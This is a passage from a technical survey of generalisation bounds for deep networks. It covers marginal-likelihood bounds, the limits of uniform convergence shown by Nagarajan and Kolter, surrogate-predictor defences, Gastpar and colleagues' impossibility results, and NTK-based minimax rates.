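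The bound can still apply when SGD only roughly matches random draws. Suppose SGD never finds any function more than k times as often as random draws do. A set of bad functions with probability γ under random draws then has probability at most kγ under SGD, and correcting for this adds ln k to the numerator. At n = 10,000, even k = 10^20 would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the bound in the earlier example. But nobody has measured k. The experiments distinguish functions only by their outputs on 100 images or fewer, and the label-noise result suggests that k could sometimes be enormous.

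### A bound that does not depend on the optimiser

P depends only on the architecture, the initial distribution of weights and the training data, so the bound automatically passes the fragility audit's checks on optimiser, learning rate and training time. The number of weights also passes these checks, but it does not change with the difficulty of the data.

An experiment by Mingard and colleagues, using Adam with cross-entropy loss on the same MNIST task, shows what the bound misses as a result.

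| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

The bound is identical in all four rows, although the error more than doubles between the first and the third. With squared loss the trend reversed, and larger batches generalised better. Because the bound stays the same when only the optimiser, learning rate or batch size changes, its sign-error in those comparisons is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

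Valle-Pérez and Louis accept this limitation. Following Mingard and colleagues, they separate the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from the question of how tuning makes a good network somewhat better. Their bound addresses the first question. For the second, they suggest combining the bound with a measure of flatness, although flatness measures also have problems when the optimiser changes.

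This division is reasonable for the MNIST example, where all four errors are far below the 50% expected from guessing. It is harder to defend for the noisy labels, where SGD made more than twice as many errors as functions drawn at random from those that fit the same data. The method used to find a function had a large effect there, which P can't reflect.

### Width and feature learning

The Gaussian-process estimate also assumes infinite width, so it gives the same value for networks of width 100 and 10,000. It fixes in advance how similarly the network treats any two images, whereas real networks can change this during training as their hidden layers adapt to the task, a process called feature learning. Zhang and Louis note that feature learning can be crucial to how fast error falls with more data on some datasets, and that finite networks can outperform their infinitely wide counterparts.

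These two gaps come from the estimate of P. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that the theorem might capture the effect of width if someone could calculate P for finite networks. But a better estimate of P would still give SGD and Adam the same bound, because the theorem's bound does not depend on the optimiser.

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that the bound may be stable only because it omits things that matter in practice, and that it could be seen as measuring how well the Gaussian process performs. They reply that they use it as a "calibration tool, not an oracle". It has the invariances a good measure should have and follows the difficulty of the data in the cases they tested, so it provides a standard for other measures. They also argue against judging it on differences caused by the optimiser, because it was not designed to explain them.

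The defence succeeds for changes in the data. The bound responds to label noise and dataset difficulty but does not change by orders of magnitude when the learning rate does, so a measure can respond to the data without being as fragile as the path norm. For changes in the optimiser, a bound should be expected to stay constant only where the true error is also nearly constant.

Zhang and Louis propose testing the marginal-likelihood bound where the Gaussian process is a poor model, such as in training with heavy data augmentation or on tasks that depend on feature learning. If the bound stopped following the error there, while a measure computed from the trained network and unaffected by rescaling still followed it, that would be evidence that the trained weights contain information about generalisation that P lacks.

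## Proofs that some kinds of bound cannot be tight

Most of the bounds above are either loose or owe their tightness to held-out examples. Two papers show that there are limits to how much better proofs can help. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found simple problems on which uniform convergence, the most common proof technique, fails to give a tight bound even though the trained model generalises well. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no formula based on the training set and the trained model can be tight for every algorithm and every data distribution, however it is derived.

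### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter first trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. They stopped training each network when it classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. The table shows how each quantity changed with the number of training examples n.

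| Quantity | Changes as | With ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance from starting weights | at least n^0.4 | grows at least 2.5 times |
| Product of spectral norms | about n | grows about 10 times |
| Two norm-based margin bounds | at least n^0.68 | grow at least 4.8 times |

The two bounds divide by √n, but the norms in the numerator grow faster than √n, so the bounds increase with n. An older bound based on the number of weights would shrink as 1/√n.

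Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds still grew with the training set size n when they used larger margins, and that the distance from the starting weights still grew with n when they trained with squared loss. Measuring distance from a different centre would not help either, because networks trained from the same starting weights on two separate samples also ended further apart as n increased. The bounds' trend with n improved with larger batches, so it depends on a training hyperparameter.

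### What uniform convergence requires

These bounds all rest on uniform convergence. For a class of models H, a uniform-convergence bound is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set S,

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H

A smaller class can have a smaller ε. After the random-label experiment, researchers therefore tried to restrict H to the networks that SGD tends to find, such as those with small norms. Nagarajan and Kolter take this idea as far as it can go:

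1. Choose a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Keep only the models that the algorithm returns on those training sets.
3. Pair every remaining model with every training set in the collection, and find the largest difference between true and empirical risk.

The tightest possible uniform-convergence bound for that algorithm and distribution is the smallest value that any choice in step 1 can give. Some of the pairs in step 3 match a model with a training set that would have produced a different model. These pairs could never occur in practice, but the counterexample relies on them.

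### A linear classifier with a vacuous bound

In the example, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is a D-dimensional random normal vector with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. The algorithm starts a linear classifier at zero and takes a gradient step of size 1 for each example. For any batch size, the final weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

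Suppose D = 1,024n. The table gives the classifier's score multiplied by the true label, so a positive total means a correct answer. Each total varies by about 1 from example to example.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies about 0.003% of new examples. The argument that uniform convergence can't show this has four steps:

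1. Reversing the noise part of every training example gives a mirror set S′. Normal noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely as S.
2. The classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong, although its true risk is almost zero.
3. A collection with probability at least 1 − δ misses S with probability at most δ, and misses S′ with probability at most δ. If δ is at most ¼, the collection contains both at least half of the time.
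4. The collection therefore contains some training set together with its mirror. The model trained on the first has an empirical risk of 1 on the second, so ε is almost 1.

Restricting the class further would not help, because the argument still works when every model in it has a true risk close to zero.

However, the empirical risk on S′ is far above the true risk, which doesn't invalidate an upper bound on the true risk. A technique that only ruled out a true risk far above the empirical risk could therefore give a tiny ε here. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem does not cover such a technique, but point out that existing techniques bound the gap between the two risks in both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with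 explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### The same effect in a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the effect in an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions, and the two classes lay on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. They trained the network with SGD on n examples, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, and test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

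They built the mirror set by moving each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switching its label. This set is again as likely as the original, but the trained network misclassified every point in it. The decision boundary bent around each training point, while near new points it usually ran between the spheres, as it should.

From this they conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many microscopic fluctuations near the training data. The fluctuations hardly affect test error but make uniform convergence fail. The conjecture would explain why the successful bounds cover compressed or randomised networks, since either change could remove the fluctuations. But the spheres are an artificial problem, and the experiment doesn't show that networks trained on photographs behave the same way.

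### Analysing a nearby predictor instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do useful work if one applies it to a different predictor. For a trained model h and a surrogate Q, which may be randomised, the generalisation gap averaged over training sets is the average of

[R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

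Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. The surrogate can make training errors that h does not make, and the last term accounts for them.

One of their examples uses 40-bit inputs. The learned classifier is correct everywhere except on the training inputs with every bit flipped. With 1,000 training examples, its true risk is at most one in a billion. The set of flipped inputs is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the classifier gets all of it wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before.

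The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. This leaves the average true risk unchanged, but reduces the chance of an error on a given opposite to about 1 in 2^k. The theorem then bounds the average gap of the original classifier. For 1,000 examples, the bound is vacuous at k = 10, about 25% at k = 15 and 0.7% at k = 20.

Their other example is linear regression with more weights than training examples, where the model fits noisy labels perfectly. The surrogate is the model fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Under conditions on the inputs that Bartlett and colleagues call "benign", the surrogate's gap shrinks uniformly, and the original model's risk approaches the lowest possible value. Negrea and colleagues originally claimed this under weaker conditions, but withdrew the claim after Alexander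 Tsigler found an error.

The reply makes uniform convergence usable as one part of a proof, but not as a direct bound on the trained model. Each surrogate also required knowledge that nobody has for a deep network, such as where the label noise is. Negrea and colleagues warn that a badly chosen surrogate makes the argument circular. If Q is the distribution of h over all possible training sets, the middle term is the gap to be bounded. The information bound of Peng and colleagues came close to being circular in this way.

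### No formula is tight for every algorithm and distribution

The result of Gastpar and colleagues does not depend on how a bound is proved. They define "overparameterised" by what algorithms can learn from n examples, rather than by the number of weights. The definition starts from a class of models and a finite list of distributions, each of which some model in the class labels without error. The setting is overparameterised if, when the distribution is picked at random from the list, no algorithm can reach a true risk below α with probability at least 1 − β. A class whose VC dimension is much larger than n meets the definition for a suitable list, and this includes most deep networks.

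They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true risk for every combination of algorithm and distribution. They prove that no bound that depends only on the training set, the trained model and the hypothesis class is uniformly tight in an overparameterised setting. If the class has VC dimension d and the training set has n ≤ d/2 examples, any such estimate misses the true risk by about (d − n)/(4d), or at least 12.5 percentage points, on a large share of combinations.

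A small example shows how the proof works. Take 100 images, all equally likely to appear in future, and toss a coin to decide the true label of each. The training set contains 50 of them. Now compare two cases:

- The algorithm happens to return the true labels of all 100 images, so the true risk is 0.
- The algorithm returns the correct labels for the 50 training images and random labels for the rest, so the true risk is about 25%.

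In both cases, the returned labels match the training set and look like coin tosses on all other images. The training set and the model have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a formula that depends only on them cannot distinguish the two. An estimate of 12.5% is wrong by 12.5 points in both, and any other estimate does worse in one of them. A valid upper bound must usually be about 25% or more to cover the second case, so it is usually at least about 25 points too high in the first. With 100 training images out of 10,000, the true risk in the second case is 49.5%, so a valid bound is nearly vacuous in both.

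Ebtekar and colleagues state the counting fact behind this as a "No Free Lunch" theorem. Among all functions that agree with the observed labels, every possible label is equally common at each unobserved input.

Margin bounds are a more familiar example. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a flat boundary separates the classes, and an algorithm always returns that boundary. The generalisation gap is zero, but some training points lie very close to the boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

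Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers VC, norm, margin and sharpness bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, and some compression bounds. They accept that other researchers may disagree about which bounds it covers.

### Knowing the algorithm is not always enough

In the 100-image example, the two cases involve different algorithms, so a formula that also depended on the algorithm might distinguish them. Gastpar and colleagues next prove that if an algorithm learns one group of distributions well, and samples from that group often look like samples from another group that it can't also learn, then no such formula can accurately estimate the algorithm's true risk on both groups.

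The main example uses parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose inputs have 11 bits, there are 10 training examples, and the true function is equally likely to be any of the 2,048 parity functions. If any parity function that doesn't depend on the last bit fits the data, the algorithm returns one.

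With probability 29%, the first ten bits of the training inputs are linearly independent. Exactly two parity functions then fit the data, one that ignores the last bit and one that uses it, and each is equally likely to be the true function. The algorithm returns the one that ignores the last bit, so its true risk is either 0 or 50%. Because the algorithm and the training set are the same either way, any estimate misses by at least 25 points in at least half of these cases, or 14% of the time overall, which is the figure in the theorem. The paper also proves that, for a similar problem with 11 labels, any estimate misses by about 45 points at least 40% of the time.

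An algorithm that always returned the same function would be easy to assess from its training error, but it would learn nothing. Gastpar and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between learning well and being able to verify that learning succeeded.

It's less clear whether the theorem applies to image classifiers, such as a ResNet trained on photographs. It does apply to some neural networks, because simple networks can represent parity functions and some specially designed ones can learn a suitable subset of them with SGD.

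### Which algorithms have tight bounds

In the follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study what separates algorithms that have tight bounds from those that do not. They judge an estimate by its average success over a fixed family of distributions.

One negative result from Gastpar and colleagues concerns algorithms that always return a function from some preferred set when one fits the data. If the VC dimension is large enough, there is a preferred set for which every estimate is off by at least 25 points at least a sixth of the time. The result holds only if the training set is no larger than a tenth of the square root of the VC dimension. A training set of 50,000 images would therefore require a VC dimension of at least 250 billion, far more than one would expect for the networks of one or two million weights in the random-label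 experiment. Gastpar and colleagues list larger training sets as an open problem.

A tight bound does exist if the algorithm is stable enough, meaning that removing several training examples barely changes its loss. One can again use a held-out test, setting some examples aside, training on the rest and counting errors on those set aside. Stability implies that the model trained on all the data has nearly the same risk as the model tested this way.

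They also show that tight bounds exist if and only if the true risk varies little once the training set is known, a condition that *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation V_α* (2026) summarises. In the parity example, the risk is 0 or 50% with equal probability even when the training set is known, so its standard deviation is 25 percentage points.

### Do the theorems matter for real data?

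Gastpar and colleagues list several objections to their own interpretation. Their definition of overparameterised may not describe the cases people care about, and some published bounds may depend on the algorithm or distribution in ways the theorems do not cover. Uniform tightness may also be unnecessary, because anyone can apply a bound to a trained model and check whether it is tight.

The last objection seems right to me. True risk can't be negative, so a valid bound of 5% is within five percentage points of it, whatever a theorem proves about other distributions. Also, almost all the labellings in lists such as the 100 coin tosses are random, whereas real labels are highly structured.

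The theorems are more useful as a reason to state a bound's assumptions explicitly. Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound was non-vacuous on MNIST, but with the same priors it cannot be tight for roughly half of the combinations in the theorem. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that its success depends on an unstated assumption, for example that SGD finds a flat minimum not too far from the starting weights. The same applies to the compression bounds that are non-vacuous in practice, which assume that the data have a short description in the chosen code. In 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues still considered it unclear whether guarantees against overfitting apply to practical networks, and cited results on both sides.

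The two impossibility results also cover different cases. Nagarajan and Kolter fix one distribution and one algorithm, and show that uniform convergence fails even when we know both. Gastpar and colleagues allow any technique but require it to work across many distributions. They called their results more general and stronger in their 2023 preprint, and added in the version published in 2024 that the two are "technically incomparable".

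### What follows for a change of optimiser

The theorems do not rule out a bound that is tight for SGD, Adam and every other optimiser on one data distribution. The true risk depends only on the distribution and the returned model, so a bound can correctly give two optimisers the same value if they return the same model from the same photographs. The contradiction in the 100-image example arises because the true labels can change as well as the algorithm.

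The proofs rule out a formula that is tight for every optimiser and every possible labelling of the photographs. The parity example shows that including the optimiser in the formula does not always solve this.

Gastpar and colleagues don't discuss tracking, but a similar argument applies to it. If two models both fit the training data and each is equally likely to be the true function, a formula based on the training set and the models will rank them correctly only half the time. A measure with a low robust sign-error therefore also needs some assumption about the data.

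Several kinds of assumption or extra information avoid the impossibility results:

- **A limited family of distributions.** Suppose the distribution of inputs is known and some algorithm can learn every labelling in the family. One can then treat that learner's model as the truth and measure how often any other model disagrees with it, which gives a tight bound for every algorithm on that family. Gastpar and colleagues point out that an accurate learner does not guarantee a tight bound by itself.
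- **A stable algorithm.** This has to be established separately for each optimiser and range of hyperparameters.
- **More data.** Held-out labels give a test-set bound. After proving the limits of uniform convergence, Nagarajan turned in his thesis to estimating generalisation from unlabelled data.

Of these, a limited family of distributions gives the strongest robustness without extra data, because the bound then works for any optimiser. But nobody knows the distribution of real photographs or text, and it is hard to describe a family of labellings that contains the true labelling and that some algorithm can provably learn.

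### What explicit assumptions cost

In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee with explicit assumptions about both data and training. It covers squared-loss regression using fully connected networks with smooth activations. They compare the network with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that describes how an infinitely wide network learns.

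Two numbers describe the problem. The first, β, measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how many different functions the kernel can fit easily. If 2β + γ is above 1, the network's excess risk is at most about

n^(−2β/(2β+γ))

apart from constants and logarithms. No method can achieve a faster rate on all problems that meet these assumptions, which is the meaning of "minimax-optimal". Both full gradient descent and SGD reach this rate, but each needs its own width, learning rate and number of steps. The table gives these for β = ½, γ = 1 and 10,000 training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

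| | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each hidden layer | n^2.5 = 10 billion | n³ = 1 trillion |
| Training steps | √n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| Learning rate | constant | 1/√n = 0.01 |
| Excess risk | 1/√n = 0.01 | 1/√n = 0.01 |

The required width must also be multiplied by the number of input dimensions and by a constant raised to the power of the depth. Smoother targets need less width, but the requirement always grows faster than n. The theory may overstate the width needed. In an experiment with five-dimensional inputs, Zhou and colleagues found that the test error of networks only 64 to 512 units wide approached the kernel's as width increased.

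The result is also limited in what it can explain. At these widths, the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights, so its hidden layers hardly adapt to the task. Zhou and colleagues describe networks with substantial feature learning as an important open problem.

The guarantee holds for two optimisers, but only at the prescribed learning rates and stopping times, and it does not cover Adam. It also cannot be used to compute a numerical bound for a particular network, because β depends on the unknown target function and the theorem does not specify its constants.
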